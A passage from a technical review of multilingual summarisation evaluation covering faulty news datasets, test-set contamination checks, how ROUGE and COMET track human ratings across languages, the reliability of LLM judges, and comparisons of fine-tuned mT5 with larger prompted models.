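Aumiller and colleagues found the same pattern in real models. They ran the publicly available German summarisers on MLSUM's test set before and after filtering, without retraining them. Every model's score fell, in some cases by more than 20 ROUGE-1 points. Two models' ROUGE-2 scores dropped to about a fifth of their earlier level, and their outputs were the first words of each article. Another model had scored below a simple program that outputs the first three sentences before filtering. After filtering, it appeared to be the best, although its developers had started from a model trained mainly on English.

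The filter removes exactly the items on which a model can score well by copying, so a copying model's score was bound to fall. The drop shows that the original scores were poor evidence of abstractive summarisation, though the models may still be useful to somebody who just wants the gist of a news story.

The faults also went unnoticed for a surprisingly long time. MLSUM came out in 2020, and Aumiller and colleagues credit Philip May with first reporting its copied summaries, in early 2022. Many researchers work on German, and they could have spotted the problem by reading a few dozen pairs. Similar faults could last much longer in a language that few researchers work on.

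### The 97% figure for Telugu

Dahan and Stanovsky report that 97% of the Telugu samples in XL-Sum and MassiveSumm were of low quality. The figure comes from *TeSum* (Urlana, Surange and colleagues, 2022), which introduces a new Telugu dataset and has the same first author as PMIndiaSum. The 97% is the share of pairs that failed a series of automatic filters, not the share that Telugu readers judged to be poor. In XL-Sum, 338 of the 13,025 Telugu pairs passed (2.6%), and in MassiveSumm, 4,006 of 119,282 passed (3.4%).

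Most of the filters look for obvious faults, as the German ones did. The important difference is a limit on compression, defined as

compression = 1 − (length of summary ÷ length of article)

Urlana and colleagues accepted only compression values between 50% and 80%, because they wanted a summary to include all the relevant information. For a 400-word article, that means a summary of 80 to 200 words. XL-Sum's summaries are usually one or two sentences. In Hindi their average compression is 93%, which would give a 28-word summary of the same article. Hasan and colleagues present this brevity as a strength of their dataset.

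The table uses the counts in *TeSum* to separate the limit on summary length from the checks for obvious faults. Pairs with obvious faults were empty, duplicated or too short, or had a summary copied from the article's opening. The remaining pairs failed because the summary was too long or copied too much or too little from the article.

| Language | Collection | Obvious faults | Summary under a fifth of the article | Passed every filter |
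|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telugu | XL-Sum | 4% | 92% | 2.6% |
| Telugu | MassiveSumm | 50% | 39% | 3.4% |
| Hindi | XL-Sum | 1% | 96% | 2.4% |
| Hindi | MassiveSumm | 41% | 51% | 5.5% |
| Marathi | XL-Sum | 5% | 88% | 4.4% |
| Marathi | MassiveSumm | 61% | 37% | 0.9% |
| Gujarati | XL-Sum | 2% | 93% | 3.7% |
| Gujarati | MassiveSumm | 57% | 42% | 0.5% |

MassiveSumm and XL-Sum score equally badly in the last column, but for quite different reasons. About half of MassiveSumm's Telugu pairs have faults that nearly anyone would object to, such as the many horoscopes that share the summary "here is today's horoscope". In XL-Sum the figure is 4%, and nearly all the other rejections are for brevity.

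To check their result, Urlana and colleagues also had three people rate 200 random pairs from each dataset, without knowing which dataset a pair came from. The raters gave each summary 0 to 4 points for each of relevance, readability and creativity. In XL-Sum, only four of the 200 pairs scored at least 3 on all three criteria, compared with 35 in MassiveSumm and 154 in TeSum.

This seems to confirm the filtering results for XL-Sum, but the ratings and the filters were based on the same idea of a summary. A score of 3 for relevance required at least 60% of the relevant information, which a single sentence can rarely supply. XL-Sum did well on readability, where 176 of its 200 summaries scored at least 3. Its low creativity scores are harder to explain, since its summaries contain many new words. One possible reason is that raters had to deduct creativity points for information from outside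 the article. TeSum also had an advantage, because its writers had followed guidelines based on the same three qualities and the same raters had already helped to remove its weaker summaries.

Hasan and colleagues used a much easier test, which was whether the summary conveyed what the article was about. "Floods have killed 12 people in Kesu" passes that test even if it leaves out most of a long article. The two teams also had only one language in common, Hindi, in which 91% passed the easier test and 2.4% passed the filters. Telugu was not among the ten languages in XL-Sum's evaluation.

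A test by Urlana and colleagues also suggests that XL-Sum and TeSum represent different tasks. A small mT5 model trained on TeSum scored 37.4 ROUGE-1 on TeSum's test set but 8.8 on XL-Sum's Telugu test set. It had learned to write summaries of about 50 words, but XL-Sum's references are much shorter.

XL-Sum's Telugu data is therefore better than "97% low quality" suggests, at least as a test of writing a one-sentence gist. It cannot support a claim that a model produces thorough summaries. It also contains some summaries that both teams would presumably reject. Seventeen Telugu articles share the summary "read these too". Another summary describes the destruction of the Syrian city of Raqqa, but the page's text is little more than an introduction to a video and never names the city, so no model could work out the summary from it.

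XL-Sum has kept its good reputation despite the criticism. *Optimizing Abstractive Summarization With Fine-Tuned PEGASUS* (2026), citing the 2021 paper, repeats that the dataset has "expert annotations" and high quality. The experts were BBC journalists writing introductions to their stories, not annotating a dataset.

### Did the models see the answers?

A model's training data may also have included the test set. Uppadhyay and colleagues collected results from earlier studies that had checked seven models for contamination with XL-Sum. Two versions of Mistral 7B, two of Gemma 2, and Aya 23 showed signs of contamination, while two versions of Llama 3.1 did not. All seven models date from 2024 or before, so the results are weak evidence about the models people use now.

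The audit ran its own tests on seven models, six of them newer. These tests covered mathematics, translation, general knowledge and paraphrase detection, but no summarisation dataset, so the audit's only results for XL-Sum are those from 2024.

STAMP, the first of the two new tests, is based on the idea that a model that has memorised a benchmark should do better on the original wording than on a paraphrase. Another language model, Qwen 3.5, wrote nine paraphrases of each benchmark item. The team compared each model's performance on the originals and the paraphrases, and flagged a model–language combination if the gap was too large to be explained by chance. They flagged 68% of combinations for PAWS-X, a paraphrase benchmark from 2019, but no more than about 4% for any of the five general-knowledge benchmarks. Their threshold could flag about 5% of combinations by chance alone, so rates this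 low are no sign of contamination.

The second, the Data Contamination Quiz, is multiple choice. GPT-4.1 rewrites a test item four times, replacing some words with synonyms, and the model under test has to pick the original from the five versions. If the original is "The minister resigned on Monday after a long dispute", one decoy might be "The minister quit on Monday after a lengthy dispute". A model that has never seen the item should be right about 20% of the time. The quiz also includes a round without the original, to check whether the model tends to pick certain positions in the list.

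Both tests need a language model to rewrite the items, and that model may write poor Amharic or Yoruba. In the quiz, GPT-4.1 changed as little as 5.8% of the text in one Amharic test, compared with 48.1% in one English test. If the decoys are almost identical to the original, even a model that memorised the original may be unable to pick it out. Uppadhyay and colleagues found eight of the 85 quizzes nearly unsolvable for this reason. Clumsy decoys cause the opposite error, because a model can reject misspelled or odd sentences without having seen the original. In STAMP, uneven paraphrases add noise that can hide a real difference.

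On AfriMGSM, a mathematics test for African languages, the models recognised 46% of the English items but only 15% of those in other languages. Their training data may have included less of the non-English material, or the non-English quizzes may have been worse. The quiz instructions name the dataset, which can also affect the answer. When the team gave models the same 100 English questions under two dataset names, one model's recognition rate changed by 23 points.

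The methods can disagree widely. Earlier studies flagged all seven models they checked for FLORES, a translation test, but STAMP flagged only 1.2% of combinations. The five flagged models are therefore a reason to distrust XL-Sum scores, but we can't tell from them how much the scores are inflated.

News datasets carry a further risk. The BBC publishes the bold paragraph and the article on the same public page, so a model can learn both from an ordinary web crawl even if its developers never download XL-Sum. Removing known copies of the dataset from the training data would not prevent this.

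### Summaries written for the purpose

The most direct remedy is to pay people to read articles and summarise them. NorSumm, a Norwegian dataset, is a small and well-documented example. Touileb, Mikhailov and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Abstractive Summarisation*, hired three native speakers with a background in journalism or media studies for six months. Each wrote a summary of the same 63 news articles, without discussing the content with the others. The instructions asked for

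- a bulleted list of at most 700 characters;
- clear, precise language that introduced no errors;
- answers to who, what, where and when, and why the story matters.

Norwegian has two official written forms, Bokmål and Nynorsk. Two of the three journalists wrote in Bokmål and the third in Nynorsk. Two of the three then translated all the summaries into the other form, which brought the total to 378 (189 originals and 189 translations). When scoring a model, Touileb and colleagues compare its output with all three references and keep the best match, so the score depends less on one journalist's choices.

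NorSumm also gives a reason to doubt *TeSum*'s 80% limit on compression. NorSumm's summaries average about 102 words and punctuation marks and its articles about 779, so the average compression is about 87%. Many of these carefully written summaries would have failed the Telugu filter.

Summaries by professional writers still contain mistakes. In the example printed by Touileb and colleagues, the article reports that Norway is producing less fruit and vegetables. One summary says that exports fell, which the article never mentions, and another misspells the agriculture minister's name. Both errors remain in the translations, even though a second person had worked through the text. The writers also reported that some articles contained too little information and required outside research, so purpose-written references, like standfirsts, can include information that is missing from the article.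 They found opinion pieces and long interviews especially hard to summarise fairly.

Touileb and colleagues object to machine-translating an English dataset, a cheaper alternative that others had tried for Norwegian with CNN/Daily Mail. They argue that the translations may sound unnatural and that the stories cover topics of little importance in Norway. A model could do well on such a test and still write stilted Norwegian or misjudge what matters in a story about local politics.

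*Cross Lingual Abstractive Summarization for Marathi* (2026) continues this practice, using machine translation to turn XL-Sum's English and Marathi data into pairs with the article in one language and the summary in the other. The paper reports no check of these translations, on the grounds that it would take too much computing. As evidence of their quality, it cites the good quality of translations of another dataset and the results of models trained on the new data. But a model can learn to imitate translated text, errors included, so good results after training do not establish that the translations are sound. Translation also keeps any faults in the original pairs, such as facts in the summary that are missing from the article.

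The drawback of purpose-written data is its small size. Dahan and Stanovsky found that human-annotated datasets are on average less than a tenth as large as automatically collected ones. NorSumm has only 63 articles, so chance has a large effect on a model's average score. If the model's scores on individual articles typically vary by 12 points around that average, the margin of error is about three points either way. With 500 articles it would be about one point. NorSumm can therefore distinguish a good model from a bad one, but not two models whose averages are a point apart.

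TeSum shows that larger purpose-written datasets are possible, though only 22% of the summaries written for it were kept. Urlana and colleagues had 347 people write 92,941 Telugu summaries. Filters removed most of them, including 52,802 that were more than half as long as the article. Raters then checked at least a quarter of each remaining batch and rejected whole batches with low average scores, which left 20,329 pairs. Urlana and colleagues estimate that 3.6% of these are still substandard, but in their own blind comparison, 46 of the 200 TeSum summaries (23%) scored below 3 on at least one quality.

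Quality matters more than scale in test data. A larger set of standfirsts measures more precisely how closely a model imitates standfirsts, but it doesn't correct the references. Scale matters more in training, because a small model may need thousands of examples and can tolerate some bad ones. Where funding for a language is limited, it would be sensible to train on filtered news data and spend the budget on a few hundred carefully written test summaries.

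New summaries also protect against contamination, although the articles themselves may still be in a model's training data. One model's summary of a NorSumm article included a quotation that was not in the article, from a man grateful for his new heart. Touileb and colleagues found a similar quotation in a different news story, which was apparently in the model's training data. They have since posted NorSumm on GitHub and Hugging Face, so developers of later models would have to exclude it from their training data to keep its references unseen.

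## Whether automatic scores agree with human readers outside English

A useful test needs a sound reference summary, and the score that compares a model's summary with that reference must rise and fall with readers' opinions of the model's summary. Koto, Lau and Baldwin (2021), in *Evaluating the Efficacy of Summarization Evaluation across Languages*, pointed out that ROUGE had become the default score for languages other than English although nobody had systematically checked it there. Later studies disagree about how well ROUGE works in these languages, partly because they asked readers different questions.

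### Why word overlap depends on grammar

Hebrew joins "the" and "in the" to the noun that follows, so *ha-bayit* (the house) and *ba-bayit* (in the house) are each one written word. The hyphens here only mark the parts. ROUGE compares whole words, so it treats these two as no more alike than "house" and "bridge". Reducing each word to its base form first, which programs called lemmatisers do, recovers the match. An invented example shows the effect on ROUGE-1:

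| | Reference | Summary | Shared words | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | the house burned down | there was a fire in the house | the, house | 0.36 |
| Hebrew | ha-bayit nisraf | hayta srefa ba-bayit | none | 0.00 |
| Hebrew, base forms | bayit nisraf | haya srefa bayit | bayit | 0.40 |

Linguists group languages by how they build words. The table uses the four groups in *Beyond N-Grams* and lists the two languages the study tested in each.

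| Type | How words are built | Example | Languages tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolating | most words have one part and keep one form | Chinese verbs have no past-tense ending | Chinese, Yoruba |
| Agglutinative | several parts in a row, with clear boundaries | Turkish *ev-ler-de*, "in the houses" | Japanese, Turkish |
| Low fusional | one ending can carry several meanings | Spanish *habló*, where *-ó* marks both the past and "he or she" | Spanish, Ukrainian |
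| High fusional | the same, but with more merging of parts | Hebrew *ba-*, which merges "in" and "the" | Arabic, Hebrew |

ROUGE scores also depend on the software used to compute them. Chinese and Japanese put no spaces between words, so a program has to split the text into words before counting them, and some versions of ROUGE discard characters outside the Latin alphabet. *Understanding LLM Behavior in Multi-Target Cross-Lingual Summarization* (2026) used a multilingual version that could remove word endings in 13 of the languages tested, including Turkish and Hindi. For Khmer, it used the program's default way of splitting text. ROUGE scores for Khmer in two different papers may therefore be based on different units of text.

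### Ratings in eight languages

Mondshine, Paz-Argaman and Tsarfaty measured the effect of these differences in *Beyond N-Grams*, which won an Outstanding Paper award at ACL 2025. They took Hebrew news articles from HeSum and those in other languages from XL-Sum, and had GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro each summarise 400 articles per language. They recruited 36 raters, who read an article and its two summaries and answered a question to show they understood the language. The raters gave each summary 1 to 4 points for coherence (whether it is grammatical and readable) and for completeness (whether it captures the main ideas). The team compared the roughly 20,000 ratings with automatic scores for the same summaries.

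The comparison is a correlation, a number between −1 and 1. At 1, scores and ratings rise together in a straight line. At 0, they have no linear relationship, and below 0, summaries with higher scores tend to have lower ratings. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in ratings that the score accounts for, so a correlation of 0.35 accounts for about 12%. If scores and ratings both follow a bell curve, then at that correlation the higher-scored of two random summaries will also be the better-rated one about 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A correlation of 0.8 would raise this to about 80%.

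Besides ROUGE, the study tested BLEU, an older word-overlap score from machine translation, and several learned metrics, including BERTScore. BERTScore uses a neural network to turn each word or piece of a word into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning in context. It matches each piece of the summary to the most similar piece of the reference, then each piece of the reference to the most similar piece of the summary, and averages the similarities. A summary that says "quit" can therefore get credit when the reference says "resigned".

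COMET is a neural network trained on translations that people had rated, so that it predicts the rating a person would give. It normally receives the original text, the translation and a reference translation. To use it for summaries, Mondshine and colleagues left the original blank and supplied only the model's summary and the reference summary.

In each cell of the table, the first number is the correlation with coherence and the second is the correlation with completeness.

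| Score | Isolating | Agglutinative | Low fusional | High fusional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.20 / 0.15 | 0.27 / 0.11 | 0.11 / 0.08 | −0.25 / −0.20 |
| BLEU | 0.03 / 0.02 | 0.03 / 0.05 | 0.11 / 0.07 | −0.30 / −0.10 |
| BLEU on base forms | – | – | 0.15 / 0.08 | 0.30 / 0.40 |
| BERTScore (multilingual) | 0.09 / 0.13 | 0.15 / 0.07 | 0.19 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.13 |
| COMET | 0.07 / 0.16 | 0.23 / 0.18 | 0.23 / 0.24 | 0.35 / 0.24 |
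| Gemini 1.0 Pro as judge | 0.15 / 0.14 | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.10 | 0.05 / 0.09 |

In the highly fusional languages, readers tended to like summaries with higher ROUGE-1 scores less. Reducing words to their base forms raised BLEU's correlation with completeness in these languages from −0.10 to 0.40, the highest figure in the table. COMET has the highest average correlation across the eight columns of figures, at about 0.21, but plain ROUGE-1 correlates better with coherence in the isolating languages.

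All these correlations are low, and disagreement among the raters explains only part of that. Their agreement averaged 0.40 for coherence, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. By a standard formula, an ideal automatic score could still reach a correlation of about 0.8 with the average of three such raters.

Averaging ROUGE over hundreds of articles mostly cancels out random errors, but it does not remove an error that always favours one model's style. Mondshine and colleagues studied only two models, so they could not test how well the scores rank a larger number of them.

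### One language behind the negative result

*Beyond N-Grams* gives results for individual languages in an appendix, and they lead to a considerably different conclusion. The table again shows coherence first and completeness second.

| Language | ROUGE-L | ROUGE-L on base forms | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0.10 / 0.10 | – | 0.08 / 0.24 |
| Yoruba | 0.14 / 0.12 | – | 0.01 / 0.06 |
| Japanese | 0.23 / 0.19 | – | 0.21 / 0.18 |
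| Turkish | 0.34 / 0.09 | 0.29 / 0.10 | 0.21 / 0.09 |
| Spanish | 0.19 / 0.13 | 0.15 / 0.10 | 0.32 / 0.14 |
| Ukrainian | 0.06 / 0.11 | 0.14 / 0.09 | 0.11 / 0.25 |
| Arabic | 0.06 / 0.10 | 0.09 / 0.12 | 0.10 / 0.23 |
| Hebrew | −0.26 / −0.21 | 0.42 / 0.46 | 0.38 / 0.17 |

The negative correlations come entirely from Hebrew. In Arabic, the other highly fusional language, ROUGE works about as well as it does in Ukrainian or Chinese, and using base forms makes almost no difference. The study therefore shows that plain ROUGE is a poor score for Hebrew, but is weak evidence about highly fusional languages as a group.

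Combining two languages can also create a correlation that neither has alone. BLEU's correlation with coherence is −0.16 in Hebrew and 0.06 in Arabic, but −0.30 when the two are pooled. The average coherence rating was 3.8 in Hebrew and 2.6 in Arabic. If BLEU scores run lower in Hebrew, the pooled data will link low BLEU with high ratings, even if BLEU is no worse at telling one Hebrew summary from another.

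The Hebrew ratings contain an error. Their reported standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 1.1, but ratings that average 3.8 on a scale from 1 to 4 cannot have a standard deviation above about 0.8. Perhaps the Hebrew raters used a different scale, or somebody miscopied a figure. Since so much depends on the Hebrew results, it would be worth checking the published data before relying on the exact numbers.

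COMET's advantage in low-resource languages calls for similar caution. Mondshine and colleagues recommend it for these languages based on a pooled correlation of 0.24 with completeness, but the correlation for Yoruba alone is 0.06. They classified languages as high- or low-resource by their share of GPT-3's training data, with a threshold of 0.1%, but made an exception for Arabic (0.03%), which they say was partly because raters were available. Arabic therefore counts as high-resource even though its share is smaller than that of Turkish (0.06%), which counts as low-resource.

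### Deliberately damaged summaries

Mondshine and colleagues damaged a third of the summaries on purpose because most summaries in an earlier round of ratings had received such similar marks that the team could not tell good scores from bad ones. They reduced coherence by moving sentences around and replacing words with their base forms, and completeness by swapping names and inserting a sentence from another article.

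Some of this damage directly affects the scores under test. In one of the study's examples, "The athletes are preparing for the championship" becomes "The athlete be prepare for the championship". If the reference matched the original sentence, this change would cut ROUGE-1 from 1.00 to 0.57. Plain ROUGE would appear to detect incoherence, but the drop would come only from mismatched word forms. A score computed on base forms would stay at 1.00 despite the damage.

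Damaging summaries by swapping names makes ROUGE-1 look worse at measuring completeness, because changing "Ghana beat Togo" to "Togo beat Ghana" leaves the score unchanged.

The way the team damaged the text also varied with the type of language. They had no lemmatiser for Chinese, Japanese or Yoruba, so in those languages they removed random words and replaced conjunctions. Chinese and Yoruba are the two isolating languages in the study, and Japanese is one of the two agglutinative ones. Some of the difference between language types may therefore come from the kind of damage rather than the grammar.

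However, the damage does not easily explain the improvement in Hebrew. Scoring on base forms hides one kind of damage, so it should weaken the correlation with coherence. It did so slightly in Turkish and Spanish, but in Hebrew the correlation rose by 0.68.

The models tested, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, date from 2023 and early 2024, and current models write much better summaries. Ratings of good summaries are closer together, which makes it harder to distinguish the summaries with any automatic score. If no summaries were deliberately corrupted, the correlations for today's models could be even lower.

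### Other studies and the size of their samples

Mondshine and colleagues calculate that a reliable correlation needs about 400 rated summaries per language, and criticise earlier studies for using fewer. Their own Japanese data has 188 annotations, or about 63 summaries if three people rated each one, as the study describes. With so few summaries, the true value behind a measured correlation of 0.25 could easily be close to zero or nearer 0.5. They also write that they had only one Japanese rater, which is hard to reconcile with the agreement figure they report for Japanese raters.

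The number of summaries needed to detect a correlation depends on its strength. Detecting a weak correlation of around 0.14 takes about 400 summaries. Koto and colleagues found correlations of about 0.7 for ROUGE-1, and their 270 summaries in each of eight languages were enough to estimate these with a margin of error of less than 0.1.

| Language | ROUGE-1 in Koto and colleagues | ROUGE-1 in *Beyond N-Grams* |
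|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0.80 / 0.79 | 0.09 / 0.10 |
| Turkish | 0.81 / 0.83 | 0.33 / 0.08 |
| Spanish | 0.53 / 0.67 | 0.18 / 0.13 |

The two studies measured different things. Koto and colleagues showed people the reference and the model's summary, without the article, and asked how much of the information in one they could find in the other. The first number in their column is for how much of the summary appears in the reference, and the second is for how much of the reference appears in the summary. ROUGE calculates something similar. The high correlations show that ROUGE is a fair measure of how much content two texts share. If the reference is a poor summary, a model's summary can share a lot of content with it and still serve readers badly.

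German had the highest ROUGE-1 correlations in the study, at 0.88 and 0.89. The German texts came from MLSUM, in which Aumiller and colleagues later found many reference summaries copied word for word from the articles. A model that copies the same passage will get top scores on both ROUGE and human evaluation, which may explain some of the agreement.

Forde, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Re-Evaluating Evaluation for Multilingual Summarization*, had people compare pairs of summaries in English, Chinese and Indonesian. They concluded that the standard scores did not measure quality reliably, especially in Chinese and Indonesian. Koto and colleagues had found ROUGE-1 more accurate in those two languages than in English. Both findings may be right, because choosing the better of two summaries is a harder test for a score than measuring shared content. But Forde and colleagues describe their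 dataset as a small pilot, and Mondshine and colleagues object that the study does not report whether its correlations could be due to chance.

Some researchers have tried to manage without new ratings. *Does Summary Evaluation Survive Translation to Other Languages?* (2021) machine-translated 1,700 English summaries into seven languages and kept the original English ratings. This costs less than collecting new ratings, but a summary that was fluent in English keeps its high rating even if the Hindi translation is garbled. Han, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Efficient Multilingual Text Summarization Meta-Evaluation*, found that translating summaries into English before scoring them worked better than the alternatives. That avoids the problem of word endings, but a good translation program may also correct bad grammar in the summary before it is scored. Mondshine and colleagues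 report that this study covered only 90 summaries per language.

The best support for COMET comes from a much larger set of ratings. *SteerEval* (Casola, Shim and colleagues, 2026) used SEAHORSE, which has at least 2,600 rated summaries in each language's test set, none of them artificially damaged. Trained raters had answered six yes-or-no questions about each summary, such as whether it was grammatical and whether the article supported everything in it. COMET's average correlation with their answers was modest but positive in all five languages, at 0.25 in German, 0.27 in Spanish, 0.29 in Vietnamese, 0.36 in Russian and 0.38 in Turkish.

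COMET did worse than one of the language-model scores at judging whether the article supports the summary, which is unsurprising because COMET is not given the article in this set-up. Many XL-Sum references contain facts that are missing from the article, and COMET may give a higher score to a summary that invents the same facts.

### The case for LLM judges

An LLM judge can score a summary against the article itself, so it does not need a reference summary. It can recognise *ba-bayit* as a form of the word for house without a lemmatiser built for that language. It can also score grammar, accuracy and completeness separately. For a language with no sound reference summaries, a judge may be the only automatic option.

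*LexLattice* (2026), a study of legal summaries in 24 languages, illustrates how an LLM judge can correct for ROUGE's problem with word endings. Claude Sonnet 4.5 compared each summary with a list of separate legal statements taken from the reference and marked each statement as covered, partly covered or missing. A statement counts as covered whatever grammatical form its words take. The results broadly confirmed the ROUGE results.

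In the SEAHORSE comparison, Casola and colleagues tested how well small open models, used as judges, agree with human readers. When asked directly for a verdict, Llama 3.2 with three billion parameters had correlations close to zero in four of the five languages, while Aya Expanse with eight billion reached 0.21 to 0.25. COMET's correlations were higher in every language, but they cover only the summaries that had a reference. In *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025), GPT-4o was the most stable judge, but no judge was best on every quality.

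### The same summary in another language

A fair LLM judge should give the same verdict on the same summary in Thai and in French. Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested this with five judges, five tasks and 25 languages. For summarisation, they took 142 how-to guides that exist in many languages, each with a human-written summary, and asked the judges whether each summary was correct.

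The study measured consistency with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement across languages and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It reports an average of about 0.3, although the values in its table average 0.24 for yes-or-no verdicts and 0.17 for grades from 1 to 5. Yes-or-no verdicts on summaries were more consistent, at 0.33. The last column below, calculated from the two columns before it, gives the chance that a judge reaches the same verdict on one summary in two languages.

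| Judge | Summaries accepted | Kappa | Same verdict in two languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66% | 0.54 | 79% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 68% | 0.35 | 72% |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 90% | 0.34 | 88% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 60% | 0.23 | 63% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 56% | 0.17 | 59% |

GPT-4o has the highest kappa, but Aya Expanse gives the same verdict more often. Kappa subtracts the agreement expected by chance, and a judge that accepts nearly everything will often agree with itself by chance. In *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026) warn that kappa can fall close to zero for this reason when nearly all the texts are good, even though the verdicts mostly match. Some of Fu and Liu's low values may therefore exaggerate the inconsistency. This doesn't explain GPT-3.5 Turbo's result, since its verdicts matched only 59% of the time.

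Consistency is also different from accuracy, since a judge that approved every summary would be perfectly consistent but useless. Fu and Liu had no human ratings and treated every human-written summary as correct, so GPT-4o may have been right about some of the third it rejected.

One suggested remedy is to take the majority vote of three open models. For yes-or-no verdicts on summaries, this raised kappa to 0.42, higher than any of the three alone. For grades, the vote did about as well as the best of the three.

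### The choice of judge and prompt

Mehrabi and colleagues collected over a million scores from four open models acting as judges, using nine ways of writing the instructions and 27 languages. The summaries being judged were the references in XL-Sum, MLSUM and a Catalan dataset. The choice of judge accounted for 44% of the variation in the summary scores, the style of the instructions for 6% and the language for 3%. A score of 3.9 for one summariser therefore cannot be compared with a 3.6 for another if the scores came from different judges.

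The same change to the instructions can help one judge and hurt another. When the team translated the instructions into the language of the text, Gemma 3's average mark across tasks rose by 0.83 on a five-point scale, while Aya Expanse's fell by 0.32 overall and by 2.16 for Yoruba texts. Native speakers had checked only some of the translated instructions, so part of the Yoruba drop may come from poor Yoruba in the prompt.

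Judge models may also be biased in ways that human readers are not. For example, *Comparing Approaches to Automatic Summarization in Less-Resourced Languages* found that M-Prometheus, a judge model trained for multilingual use, favoured large models.

Mehrabi and colleagues compared the judges with human ratings, but their only human ratings of summaries were for English. The researchers therefore cannot tell whether Gemma's higher marks or Aya's lower ones were closer to what a Yoruba reader would have given.

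### How often researchers check their judges

*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviews published work that used LLM judges outside English. Its search of the main archive of language-processing papers, up to November 2025, found 650 that mention LLM judges. Only 49 of these also mention several languages or low-resource languages, and 33 of those 49 used a model to evaluate text.

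| Check on the judge | Papers |
|---|---|
| compared with human ratings or known correct answers in at least one language | 23 |
| checked only for consistency | 2 |
| not checked | 8 |

Some of the 23 papers checked the judge in only one of their languages. One team built a judge for conversations in English, French, German, Italian and Chinese, but compared it with human ratings only in English. So fewer than 23 papers validated the judge in every language they used, and the review does not give the exact number. Three of the eight papers that did no check used the judge on text in low-resource languages. One of them relied on GPT-4o alone for Nepali, citing earlier work on the model's language coverage as justification.

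Papers on summarisation checked their judges more often than papers on the other tasks. Of the eight papers that used judges on summaries, all but Fu and Liu's study of consistency made some comparison with people or known answers. But a check made in Hindi or Spanish is weak evidence of how well a judge works in Quechua or Fijian, and none of the 33 papers covers an indigenous language of the Americas or the Pacific.

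These findings come from older judges. Fu and Liu's newest model came out in 2024, and the four main judges that Mehrabi and colleagues tested date from 2024 and 2025. The models of late 2026 are far more capable and may well be more consistent and agree more closely with human readers, which is a reason to repeat the tests in each language. Trusting a particular judge with Yoruba would still require comparing its scores for Yoruba summaries with those of people who read Yoruba.

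Such a check need not cost much. Mondshine and colleagues paid raters $2.50 for every five pairs of summaries. At that rate, three people could each rate 200 pairs for $300 in total, before platform fees. This would give a team the 400 rated summaries it needs to detect even a weak correlation. Finding raters may be harder. Mondshine and colleagues found only one for Japanese, which has more than 100 million speakers.

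## Experiments comparing models on non-English summarisation

Comparing how well models summarise Khmer or Somali means relying on the existing news datasets and scores, whatever their faults. *Comparing Approaches to Automatic Summarization in Less-Resourced Languages*, by Palen-Michel and Lignos, who also built LR-Sum, tests a range of methods on these datasets. They released it in December 2025 and published it in May 2026 at LREC, a conference on language resources. An old, small model beat much larger ones on four of the five measures, but an LLM judge gave a different result.

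### A small model against six larger ones

Palen-Michel and Lignos picked 18 languages with little summarisation data, including Amharic, Georgian, Haitian Creole, Khmer and Yoruba. They fine-tuned mT5, which has about 0.6 billion parameters, on the LR-Sum and XL-Sum training data for all languages together. They repeated examples from languages with less data so that those with more would not dominate.

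The six competing models were general-purpose and received only instructions. The team first tested Mixtral 8x7B, Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) and Aya-101 (13 billion). After getting better hardware, they added Gemma 3 (27 billion), Aya Expanse (32 billion) and Llama 3.3 (70 billion).

In Khmer, mT5 had a ROUGE-L score of 31.3 and Llama 3.3 had 15.0. The mT5 score comes from the team's earlier work on LR-Sum, and the model reached 35.1 when they retrained it. The table compares the new mT5 scores with the best of the six prompted models in each language. All the test articles are from Voice of America, and the second column gives the number of Voice of America training examples in each language.

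| Language | Training examples | mT5 | Best prompted model | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 0 | 24.4 | 21.8 | 3 |
| Somali | 0 | 28.6 | 23.8 | 5 |
| Shona | 383 | 21.8 | 16.7 | 5 |
| Haitian Creole | 452 | 23.2 | 20.5 | 3 |
| Georgian | 511 | 25.5 | 20.1 | 5 |
| Kurmanji Kurdish | 791 | 27.5 | 19.7 | 8 |
| Armenian | 920 | 27.7 | 20.9 | 7 |
| Macedonian | 1,223 | 21.4 | 18.4 | 3 |
| Sorani Kurdish | 1,230 | 39.2 | 29.8 | 9 |
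| Khmer | 3,888 | 35.1 | 15.0 | 20 |
| Burmese | 7,921 | 37.9 | 23.9 | 14 |
| Lao | 11,964 | 37.0 | 23.5 | 13 |
| Pashto | 14,353 | 35.0 | 28.7 | 6 |

mT5 wins in every row, but Khmer is the extreme case. In eight of the 13 languages the lead is seven points or less. On the BBC articles in XL-Sum, where the team tried only the three smaller rivals, the lead over Aya-101 in Igbo was less than one point (30.2 to 29.4).

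### Extra training data from Wikipedia

Palen-Michel and Lignos also tried to make up for the shortage of training examples with Wikipedia articles, which are available in all 18 languages but have no reference summaries. They created article–summary pairs in three ways:

- **Extractive training.** A program called LexRank picks two central sentences from the article, and these serve as its summary.
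- **Self-training.** An mT5 model that has already learned from news summaries writes a summary of the article.
- **Back-summarisation.** LexRank picks two sentences, and a model trained to work backwards writes a new article to go with them.

They tested these methods on the seven smallest languages in LR-Sum, training a separate mT5 model for each language with up to 6,000 extra pairs. No method was best in every language. The most successful one raised ROUGE-L from 20.2 to 23.9 in Kurmanji but only from 27.5 to 28.5 in Khmer, whose Wikipedia had just 4,323 articles of useful length. Back-summarisation lowered the Armenian score from 20.2 to 15.6. Two-thirds of the words in the resulting Armenian summaries did not occur in the articles, which suggests that the summaries were about something else.

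Real summaries in other languages usually helped more than artificial ones in the same language. The mT5 model trained on all the languages beat the single-language models in six of the seven, and adding Wikipedia pairs to its training data did not clearly improve it.

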